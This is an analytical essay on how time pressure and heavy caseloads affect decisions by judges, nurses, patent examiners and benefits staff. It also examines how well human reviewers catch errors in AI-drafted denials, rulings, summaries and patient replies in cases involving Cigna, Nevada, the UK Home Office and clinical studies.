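Danziger and colleagues and Hirshleifer and colleagues both drew on ego depletion, a theory that Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998. It holds that self-control and careful decisions use up a limited mental resource. Early experiments seemed to support it, but in 2016 Hagger and colleagues coordinated a test in many laboratories and found no discernible effect. Baumeister and Vohs objected that the task in that test was too weak to deplete anyone. Vohs then led another test in 36 laboratories, and in 2021 she and her colleagues reported an effect close to zero.

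These failures remove one explanation for the parole and analyst results but not the results themselves. The laboratory tasks lasted minutes, and people can get tired over a day without using up a limited mental resource. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who took part in the 2016 test, still thought the phenomenon was real and resembled ordinary cognitive fatigue. Without the theory, researchers have less reason to expect a large effect after a couple of hours and more reason to examine what else changes during the day.

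### Doctors and nurses late in a shift

Much of the recent research on decision fatigue comes from healthcare, which accounts for 13 of the 23 articles in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026). Many of the earlier studies found evidence of decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites Linder and colleagues, who found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, and Philpot and colleagues, who found that doctors prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Persson and colleagues found that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40% of patients for an operation at the start of a half-day shift, but only about 20% by the end.

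Tired doctors did more in two of these studies and less in the other, and researchers can call either the easy option. If they choose the direction after seeing the data, they can count almost any trend over a day as fatigue. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, at least stated a hypothesis, which was that family doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, benzodiazepines and opioids as the day went on because prescribing takes less effort.

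Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), including Persson, tried to prevent this in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* by registering their predictions and methods before getting the data. They studied 174 nurses on a Swedish telephone service who rated how urgently each caller needed care, from 0 to 4. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating for the caller's type of complaint, and would give higher ratings to be safe.

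The dataset covers 231,076 calls, but the main tests used far fewer. The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped and callers reached whichever nurse was free. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls. Those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The other test compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break.

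| | Odds of giving the usual rating | Change in urgency rating |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift compared with start | 7% higher (from 6% lower to 20% higher) | +0.07 |
| Before a break compared with after | 9% lower (from 23% lower to 6% higher) | −0.06 |

A nurse who gives her usual rating to half of her callers when fresh would give it to about 52% at the end of a shift, with a margin of error from about 48% to 55%. That range excludes a change as large as the one on the parole boards.

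Andersson and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That ratio depends on how large an effect one expects. Their model allowed for changes of ten steps or more on a scale with only five ratings, so any realistic effect would fit it poorly. If one instead expects effects of about a fifth of a step, a rough recalculation for the rise of 0.07 at the end of a shift shows that the data favor neither possibility by much. The results are good evidence against a large effect on these ratings but not against a small one.

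In the same records, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning, 19.3% around six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. Ordinary clinics close in the evening, and people who ring at midnight probably have more serious problems, so the rise alone doesn't show that nurses get more cautious as they tire. Similarly, an office that looked only at its officers' decisions by the hour could see a false sign of fatigue if the difficult files tend to reach them in the afternoon.

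The nurses also had software that guided them through each caller's symptoms. Andersson and colleagues wanted to study how its use varied but could not get the data. Such records could show whether nurses follow the software more closely in their seventh hour than in their first. If someone also reviewed the calls, the records could show whether nurses miss more of the software's mistakes by then.

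## What rising caseloads do to judges and patent examiners

A busy period often brings different cases as well as more of them, just as the time of day seems to have changed which callers reached the Swedish nurses. To separate the effect of workload from the effect of different cases, researchers look for natural experiments, in which workload changes for reasons unrelated to the cases under study. They have found several involving judges and patent examiners.

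### A flood of immigration appeals

In 2002 the US Department of Justice set out to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases, and its immigration appeals board began deciding cases about twice as fast. Many people who lost there appealed to the federal circuit courts, mostly to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40%, while those in the other circuits changed far less.

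*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined what happened to the two courts' civil appeals, in areas such as contracts, injuries and copyright. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the courts of appeals, so they could not have affected the civil cases by crowding the trial courts first. Huang left out criminal and prisoners' appeals because the law on them had recently changed.

Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's ruling in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit did so in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower than expected from Huang's comparison with the other circuits. In the Second Circuit, roughly four in ten appellants who would previously have won something now lost. The result was similar when Huang excluded people without lawyers and cases involving the federal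 government.

A second test comes from an earlier staffing crisis in the Second Circuit, when five of the court's 13 seats fell vacant between 1996 and 1998 and the Senate was slow to approve replacements. Reversals fell as the vacancies accumulated and rose again once new judges arrived. A change in the court's politics cannot easily explain both the fall and the rise, because the departures and the appointments each increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

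The main weakness is that the surge hit only two courts, so anything else that changed in both at that time could have affected the result. The data also contain little information about individual cases. An overloaded court might decide its easy appeals first and put off those likely to end in a reversal, which would temporarily lower the reversal rate even if judges were as strict as ever. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Huang found the same decline when he grouped appeals by filing date.

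### Why affirming is less work

Like the benefits officer with a draft on her screen, appeals judges start from a finished answer that somebody else has written, and it stands unless they change it. They can often affirm it in a short order, but to reverse it they have to explain what the trial judge got wrong. Huang quotes a warning from Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeals judge, that courts may affirm some rulings only because "a reversal will require a time-consuming, researched opinion".

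Pressure can also favour the existing ruling even if judges' trust in it hasn't changed. Another appeals judge, Patricia Wald, thought too many cases failed because someone had not raised the right point in the right way at an earlier stage. A busy court can dismiss an argument on that ground without deciding whether it was correct. This usually helps the side that won earlier, because the losing side has to show an error.

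Appeals courts resemble the benefits office only in part. An appellant's lawyer tells the court what is wrong with the ruling, whereas nobody points out the bank letter on page 31 to the officer. Appeals judges must also by law accept many of a trial judge's findings of fact unless the findings are clearly mistaken, so some of their agreement comes from this duty rather than a lack of scrutiny.

The fall in reversals also does not show that the courts missed more errors. Huang cites an old argument that appeals judges may be more likely to be right than trial judges mainly because they have more time to think. If they lose that time, they have less reason to replace the trial judge's view with their own. An overloaded court told to reverse more often might introduce errors rather than correct them. The benefits officer with six minutes per file faced the same problem when the drafts were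 more accurate than her own hurried judgement.

Richard Posner, another appeals judge, suggested in 1996 that heavy caseloads were making appeals courts defer more to trial judges. Ten years later, he wrote that the courts seemed to have absorbed the extra work "relatively painlessly". Huang's results support his earlier view, but they don't show how the change came about. The data don't identify individual judges, and the courts may have relied more on staff lawyers or visiting judges, or heard fewer oral arguments.

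### Fewer hours for each patent application

Patent examiners' default is to grant a patent rather than to affirm an earlier ruling. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can state a reason to reject it. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time to find such reasons.

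The US Patent Office cuts an examiner's time allowance by roughly 10% to 15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications completed between 2002 and 2012. They compared the same examiner at different grades, so their result does not depend on whether lenient examiners are more likely to reach the higher grades. Within a technical field, supervisors assign applications roughly at random, so promoted examiners should not receive systematically better ones.

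The table gives the time allowance in a simple field (compound tools) and a complex one (artificial intelligence). The last two columns show how many percentage points the grant rate has risen since the lowest grade, across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours, simple field | Hours, complex field | Rise in grant rate | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
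| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, with some authority to sign alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if all examiners had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

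Examiners also seemed to search less after promotion. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a specialist would have combined them. These rejections take longer than most other kinds, and their share of all rejections was five percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Among the earlier documents cited in granted patents, the share found by the examiner rather than the applicant also fell by two to five percentage points. This is only a rough measure of searching because it leaves out every application the examiner rejected.

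The extra patents appear to have been weaker than average. Some inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely than those from GS-7 examiners to have been granted in both Europe and Japan. Huang had no comparable second opinion on the civil appeals.

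The main rival explanation is that promotion brings less supervision as well as less time. Examiners gain authority to sign their own decisions in the last two steps of the table, and they may make less effort when they are supervised less closely. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which did not formally change supervision. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and then fell again if the examiner stayed at the same grade for long enough. Supervision would explain this pattern only if supervisors relaxed their checks at each promotion and then tightened them again. The pattern fits better with examiners gradually learning to work within their new allowance. However, the table shows the hours examiners were allowed, not the hours they worked, and some may have made up the difference in the evenings.

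### How a default gains without anyone trusting it

Examiners grant more patents after a promotion because, as in luggage screening, a search that ends early has the same result as a search that finds nothing. No machine recommended granting these patents, and a promotion gives examiners no reason to believe applicants more.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 patent applications are invalid (an invented figure), and that an examiner rejects an application only when she finds the document that proves it invalid.

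| Time per application | Invalid applications she detects | Patents granted | Invalid patents among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 32 of 40 | 68 | 8 |
| 10 hours | 22 of 40 | 78 | 18 |

Her opinion of the applications is the same in both rows. The grant rate rises by ten points only because she finds less, and all ten extra patents are invalid. Huang's appeals courts may have changed in a similar way if judges or their staff had less time to find errors in a ruling.

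A draft refusal in the benefits office is both a suggestion and a default, because it becomes the decision unless the officer finds something wrong with it. To separate the two effects, an office could show some officers only the software's conclusion and require them to write the decision themselves, whether or not they agree with it. They would see the same suggestion, but accepting it would save them less work.

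### Lighter caseloads in two Israeli districts

The default usually works against the person bringing a civil claim, who has to prove that the defendant owes something. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) examines what happened when judges had fewer such claims to decide. In 2012 Israel appointed six senior registrars, who can act as judges in small civil cases, to test evening hearings in two of its six magistrate's court districts. Officials chose these districts largely because their courthouses were in convenient places that already had night security. The appointments cut the number of civil cases per judge by 12% in one district and 16% in the other.

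Engel and Weinshall compared 1,925 small claims closed in 2011 or 2014. They left out the new registrars' own cases, so they measured how the other judges used their extra time.

| | Districts with lighter caseloads, 2011 → 2014 | Other districts, 2011 → 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decided the case on its merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% → 67% | 58% → 56% |
| Case ended in a settlement | 38% → 30% | 48% → 49% |
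| Average length of the ruling, in pages | 1.4 → 2.5 | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Plaintiff won everything | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

These changes seem too large for the drop in caseload to explain. A judge with 14% fewer cases has about 16% more time for each, yet the share of cases decided on their merits doubled. Engel and Weinshall suggest that the judges may have been at a point where a little more time made a great difference. Something else may also have changed in those two districts between 2011 and 2014. The researchers had cases from only those two years and could not rule this out, although the results were similar when they compared each judge's later cases with that judge's earlier ones.

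Some of their results don't fit well with one explanation they offer, that overworked judges leave things as they are by refusing claims. The lighter caseload had no detectable effect on how often judges dismissed claims or how often plaintiffs won at least part of what they wanted. Plaintiffs had at least partial success in 72% of cases, but only about 41% of cases ended in a judgment of any kind, so many settlements must have counted as partial success. Judges with more time seem to have mainly turned partial wins into full ones, rather than losses into wins.

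Settlement may have been the easy option for a busy judge, since it ends a case without a reasoned ruling. If so, extra work pushes people towards the easiest way to finish a task, as it seemed to with clinicians' alerts, rather than towards the formal default. An appeals court finishes most easily by affirming, a patent examiner by granting and a small claims judge through a settlement.

The time it took to close a case did not change detectably either. This is consistent with *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel*, which had earlier found that appointing more judges left the total number of completed cases the same because the existing judges completed fewer. Engel and Weinshall's results suggest that judges used at least some of the extra time to hear more evidence and write fuller rulings, which a count of completed cases would miss. It is unknown whether those rulings were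 more often correct, because nobody decided the same claims independently.

*Judging Fast or Slow*, a further study of the same appointments, found that lighter caseloads particularly benefited women and Arab plaintiffs. It considers three possible reasons: people's willingness to settle or withdraw, judges' efforts to avoid appeals, and judges' implicit biases. If bias is part of the reason, a heavy caseload could harm some groups much more than the overall figures suggest. To check for this, a benefits office would have to compare the outcomes of different groups of claimants in busy and quiet periods.

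### From a yearly target to hours per case

Judges who hear appeals about US disability benefits work under a target set in 2007, when the Social Security Administration told them it expected each to issue 500 to 700 decisions and dismissals a year. *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency had not documented how it arrived at this range. The agency said it had used data on past trends and the views of some regional managers.

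*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that in 2013 disability judges averaged nearly 540 cases each, while immigration judges each handled the cases of more than 1,000 people. If a judge worked 1,750 hours a year and spent all of them on cases, that would leave about 3.2 hours for each disability case and less than 1.75 hours for each person in immigration court.

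| Cases a year | Hours per case |
|---|---|
| 500, the lower end of the disability target | 3.5 |
| 540, about the disability judges' average in 2013 | 3.2 |
| 700, the upper end of the target | 2.5 |
| 1,000, just below the immigration judges' average in 2013 | 1.75 |

The 2.5 hours have to cover reading the file, holding the hearing and reaching a decision. Disability judges who sued over the target said that many files were longer than 500 pages, according to Legal News (2013). At 15 seconds a page, 500 pages take just over two hours, which leaves about 25 minutes for everything else. A judge at the upper end of the target therefore cannot read every page of such a file carefully unless she takes time from other cases.

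Dismissals make the target somewhat easier to meet. If 140 of the 700 dispositions were dismissals that took half an hour each, the judge would have three hours for each of the other 560. Staff summaries would also reduce the reading, but a summary is itself a presented suggestion about what matters in the file.

How much pressure a target creates depends on what happens to people who miss it. The judges' lawsuit alleged that the agency had formally reprimanded some of them and begun proceedings to remove others. *Trump Administration Action Against Social Security Judges Threatens Fair Access to Benefits*, from CBPP, a think tank that studies programmes for people on low incomes, discusses the administration's assertion that it can remove these judges without cause. CBPP fears that officials could use this power against judges whose decisions they dislike. Judges in that position may feel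 pressure to decide a certain way as well as quickly.

The courts of appeals may also soon get more work from the immigration system again. In February 2026 the government published an interim rule on procedures at the board whose faster decisions had set off the 2002 surge. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, which opposes the rule, expects it to harm both the people appealing and the courts of appeals. If the rule does increase the courts' caseloads, Huang's results suggest that it could also affect people with unrelated civil appeals.

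### When pressure overturns the earlier decision

Disability judges hear appeals from people whose claims the agency has already refused. If they responded to pressure as the appeals courts did, they would uphold more of those refusals when busy. But in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, a case about the target, their union alleged that judges under pressure were awarding benefits they would have denied with more time.

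This would make sense if an award takes less work than a refusal. The judge has to write a refusal that will survive another court's review, because the claimant may appeal, but a claimant who wins has no reason to. The judge would then be overturning the agency's decision because it takes less work, which is the same reason an appeals judge affirms one.

Posner (2015), the judge who had changed his mind about caseloads, wrote the court's opinion. He pointed out that hiring more judges might also change the share of claims denied, by giving each judge more time, but that nobody would call this unlawful interference with their independence. In making this legal argument, he accepted that workload might affect decisions.

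A union's allegation that caseload pressure leads disability judges to approve more claims is weak evidence, because the judges had an interest in a lower target. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, cites internal memos and statistical work that link high approval rates among these judges to high case counts and poor decisions. But that link could exist even if pressure had no effect. Generous judges may finish more cases because awards are quicker, and they might approve claims at the same rate if they had half the work.

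*Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions* (Shumway and Wilson, 2022) examines a change in workload that disability judges did not choose. After a colleague retired, the remaining judges issued about 5% more dispositions for six months. Comparing their decisions before and after the retirement avoids comparing generous judges with strict ones.

The additional load is small, though. For a judge with 540 cases a year, 5% more means about two extra cases a month and, if her hours stay the same, about nine minutes less per case. Even a precise estimate from such a change would reveal little about what happens when a caseload rises by 40%. The main threat to the design is that a retirement may change more than the workload. A retiring judge's cases may be older or harder than the ones her colleagues usually receive, and those colleagues also lose an experienced person to ask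 for advice.

### A quota and a countdown

A ten-second countdown in the laboratory sets the same limit for every case, but a judge with a yearly target can spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. Suppose she has ten cases and 25 hours. If eight of them need only an hour and a half each, she has six and a half hours for each of the other two. With a fixed limit of 2.5 hours per case, she would have to stop early on both hard cases and would leave an hour unused on each of the eight easy ones.

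Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much a quota harms difficult cases. But a judge can shift time between cases only within the period the quota covers, so a short quota works more like a countdown than a yearly one does. The Patent Office lets examiners average their hours across applications but presses them to meet their quota every two weeks. An examiner with 23.4 hours per application completes only three or four in two weeks, so one very hard application can use up most of the hours meant for the others.

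People with quotas can also save time in ways that experiments rarely allow. An appeals court can hear fewer oral arguments, a judge can encourage the parties to settle, and an office can let its backlog grow. If they use these options first, their decisions on the remaining cases may change less than laboratory results suggest. But a quota can last for years, and the time savings in the patent study persisted long after each promotion.

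Moving time to hard cases also depends on recognising them early. A patent examiner can often tell from the technology that an application will take a long time. The benefits officer has fewer clues when the software has already drafted a plausible refusal that cites a savings figure and the correct limit. The claim looks easy, so she is likely to sign the refusal early and save her time for a claim that looks more complicated.

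## Pre-written decisions and replies approved in volume

The benefits officer with a plausible draft refusal on her screen is invented, but an American insurer, the state of Nevada, the UK Home Office and many American hospitals have used or tested something similar. How many mistakes leave such an office depends on three numbers:

errors issued = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an office handles 1,000 drafts and 5% of them are wrong. If officers catch 80% of the 50 faulty drafts, 10 go out to claimants. If they catch 40%, 30 go out. Better software can make up for weaker checking. If only 2.5% of drafts were wrong, officers could catch 60% of the faulty ones and still let through 10. This calculation leaves out mistakes that officers add themselves, such as replacing a correct draft with a wrong decision.

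An office knows how many drafts it handles and often has an estimate of how many are wrong. It rarely knows what share of the wrong drafts its reviewers catch, because someone would have to identify those drafts independently and then check what the reviewers did with them.

### Denials signed in batches

In 2023 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the illnesses for which it will accept certain tests and treatments. When a claim does not match the list, software marks it for denial and passes it to one of the company's doctors. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending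 an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former doctor described 50 denials in 10 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was refused care. A former executive found the stated purpose hard to believe, because Cigna had already been paying these claims without the system.

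The doctors had many claims to handle and received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases, but they may not have been short of time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, shared among all the doctors over two months. One doctor who denied 121,000 claims would have needed about 40 hours. The speed seems to have come from the design of the process, which did not require anyone to read the file, and not from doctors rushing their reviews. At six minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 30,000 hours, or nearly 90 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

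Nobody can assess a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, but the denials were not necessarily wrong. If a health plan excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule without a doctor, but it is harder to judge from two codes that a test was not "medically necessary". Cigna gave that reason for refusing to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

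That is one wrong denial out of a very large number. ProPublica did not report how many proposed denials the doctors had stopped, and nobody checked a random sample of the ones they signed. Appeals cannot show how many denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. ProPublica later reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, had written to Cigna citing a rate of about 80% for denials overturned on appeal in another part of its business. If people had appealed 5% of the 300,000 denials and won 80% of those appeals, Cigna would have reversed 12,000. The 285,000 denials that nobody appealed would not have been reviewed again, and those cases may have been weaker, since people are more likely to appeal when they expect to win.

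Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, and at the end of March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, given Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, though they could try again. In its answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law.

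The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that one plaintiff dropped out that month, leaving two. In a second filing, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other policyholders. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. By late August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. If those pages show how often doctors rejected a proposed denial, the lawsuits could reveal more about how doctors checked the denials than the 1.2-second figure does.

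### Five minutes or thirty in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency planned for its staff to read AI-drafted rulings before approving them. When someone appeals against a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Under a contract that officials approved in 2024, a Google language model drafts the ruling from the hearing transcript, the documents and the relevant law, and the referee has to approve it. NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a project description from an association of state technology officials, lists limited staffing and the volume and complexity of appeals among the reasons for the project. Gizmodo reported that the state also had a persistent backlog left over from the pandemic.

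Officials have given very different figures for how long the referee's check would take. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), one official said the AI needed two minutes and the referee another three to five, for work that used to take hours. In 2026 a spokesperson put the review at 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

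A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said the hoped-for savings would come only "if the review is very cursory". Whether that is true depends on the case. The Nevada Independent had earlier reported that a ruling takes three hours on average to write by hand. Five minutes for the draft and 30 for the review would still save four-fifths of that time. But the agency says the simplest rulings take only ten minutes by hand. For those, five minutes of drafting plus even the shortest review, ten minutes, would take longer.

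The referee is better placed than the benefits officer in one respect. If she held the hearing herself, she has heard the witnesses and probably has a view of the case before the draft appears. She may well notice if the draft misstates what someone said, but she is less likely to notice if it ignores a document she looked at briefly. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, it did not always gather information from all the documents, and it sometimes referred to the wrong law. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed.

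The contract requires state workers to judge at least nine in ten of the tool's decisions correct. At exactly that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. Referees would let 20 of those through if they caught 80% of them, and 60 if they caught 40%. Referees also make mistakes when they write rulings themselves, so not all of these errors would be additional. The tests with old appeals measured the tool's accuracy, but not how well a referee with 15 minutes can tell its correct decisions from its wrong ones.

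Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, worried that reviewers could trust the drafts too much. Skip Daly, a state senator, expected this to happen gradually: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The pattern he described resembles the behavior of the students who kept complying with a target-detection aid after their time pressure had ended.

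By early 2026 the backlog had subsided and the agency was preparing to start using the tool within weeks, so referees may be starting with more time to check drafts than the agency expected when it ordered the tool. The Nevada Independent's opinion column *Wrong answers, faster* reports that the agency has since started using it and that claimants cannot opt out. The review times are still officials' estimates, not measurements, and the agency has not reported how many faulty drafts its referees catch.

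### Summaries of asylum interviews

A summary leaves the decision to the reader but influences which facts she has in mind when deciding. In the UK, asylum caseworkers read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which a language model summarised these transcripts. Two groups, of 60 and 45 caseworkers, each used the summaries for eight weeks, while 15 others worked without them.

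Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review the transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. These figures are approximate because the caseworkers logged their own times and the Home Office chose the two offices because they were available.

Before the pilot, specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants but left caseworkers few errors to catch, so we cannot tell from the pilot how many faulty summaries they would have noticed. If the Home Office used the tool on 1,000 interviews without the specialists, about 90 faulty summaries would reach caseworkers. The number of wrong decisions that followed would depend on how often the errors or omissions mattered and how often caseworkers found the correct details in the transcript.

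Finding the source of a statement in the transcript would have been slow, because the summaries did not say where each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said the missing references were why they saved little time, which suggests they did go back to look. In the survey, 23% of the 26 respondents, probably six people, said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

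The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions, whose size it does not give, and found them about as good with the tool as without it. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people can be unaware of such influences, just as the Israeli parole board members were unaware of the pattern in their rulings. The pilot did not compare busy caseworkers with less busy ones. The Home Office describes the job's cognitive load as high, and the tool was meant partly to reduce it.

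In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would stop faulty summaries by its summarisation tool from reaching caseworkers. In the written answer, *Asylum*, the minister, Alex Norris (2026), said in part that the department had not yet put the tool into operational use, that the tool was an aid, and that nobody could use it to decide a claim. This limits what the tool does, but it doesn't guarantee that a caseworker will notice what a summary leaves out.

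A second tool, which finds and summarises information about applicants' home countries, saved an average of 37 minutes per case in its pilot. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers. The group, which campaigns on digital rights, also published a legal opinion on both tools in March 2026. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the lawyers who wrote the opinion consider it significant that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than just organising the sources. They think applicants could challenge decisions made with the tools' help.

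### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that reviewers missed, which is not possible with the evidence from Cigna, Nevada and the Home Office. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four drafts contained errors. According to Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, one had a typographical error and another gave outdated vaccination advice. A third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and the fourth overlooked possible diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs immediate treatment.

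Doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one caught all four. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. One draft treated a child's possible ketoacidosis as a stomach bug, and only five doctors noticed, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. If doctors caught one-third of errors and 5% of 1,000 drafts were wrong, about 33 errors would reach patients.

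For each faulty draft, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent the reply unchanged, and at least 13 in total missed the error. So at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted them as careful reviewers. Likewise, the benefits officer could correct the spelling of a claimant's name in a draft refusal without looking for the bank letter.

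Biro and colleagues suggest overwork as one of several possible reasons the doctors missed errors. Primary care doctors receive nearly 50 electronic messages from patients a day, and *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that message volume rose by 157% during the pandemic. But the doctors in the study handled 18 simulated messages rather than their own inboxes, and the researchers did not vary the time or number of messages between doctors. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, which could happen without time pressure.

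The experiment also had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without a draft. Some would probably have given outdated vaccination advice anyway. It seems less likely that three-quarters of them would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own, but the experiment cannot rule that out.

Despite the missed errors, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. A satisfaction survey alone would have given a hospital little reason to investigate further.

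### Four minutes for a debt case

Courts face a similar task when a company sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor does not respond. The company asks for a default judgment, and court staff check that its papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that staff at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each case, which has about 55 pages. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, they found that 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have granted it. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

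The court staff had no AI, but the company's request for judgment was itself a presented suggestion. An audit gives some idea of how often the staff caught defective requests. Of 92 requests chosen at random, six had defects that should have stopped the judgment, but the court granted all 92.

The researchers then asked 66 law students to review such cases after 80 minutes of training. Half of the reviews came from students who also saw an AI's recommendation on each legal requirement, with supporting quotations from the papers. Every student had a ten-minute countdown for each case. Any requirement a student had not finished reviewing by then counted as satisfied, which favoured the company.

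| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per requirement | about 49 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Serious defects caught, of 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Overstated requests caught, of 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Valid cases accepted, where the check was for serious defects | 82% | 91% |

Students with the AI were faster and more accurate. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the AI had judged correctly, but caught most of the AI's mistakes. The quotations probably helped, because a student could compare a claim about the last payment date with the sentence it came from, whereas the asylum summaries had no references to their sources.

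For seven requirements, the averages come to about 5.8 minutes per case without the AI and 4.3 with it. Even the faster group took slightly longer than the court's staff do. Worledge and colleagues recorded time but did not vary it, so they could not tell whether students would still catch the AI's mistakes in four minutes. They suggest that a shorter limit might hurt people without AI more, since those people would not get through the papers, but it could also lead people with AI to stop opening the quotations.

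The court stopped none of six defective cases, while the students caught eight of 11 without AI. This difference is hard to attribute to time alone, because the students also had an explicit checklist, recent training and only 12 cases each to review. One of these may have mattered more than the extra two minutes.

### What happens to the saved time

When a draft saves time, the office has to decide whether to use that time for checking or for more cases. The invented figures below are for an officer who works seven hours a day and used to spend 18 minutes writing each decision.

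| | Files a day | Minutes per file | Writing or editing | Left for reading and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 14 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Drafts, same target | 14 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Drafts, target doubled | 28 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Drafts, target tripled | 42 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

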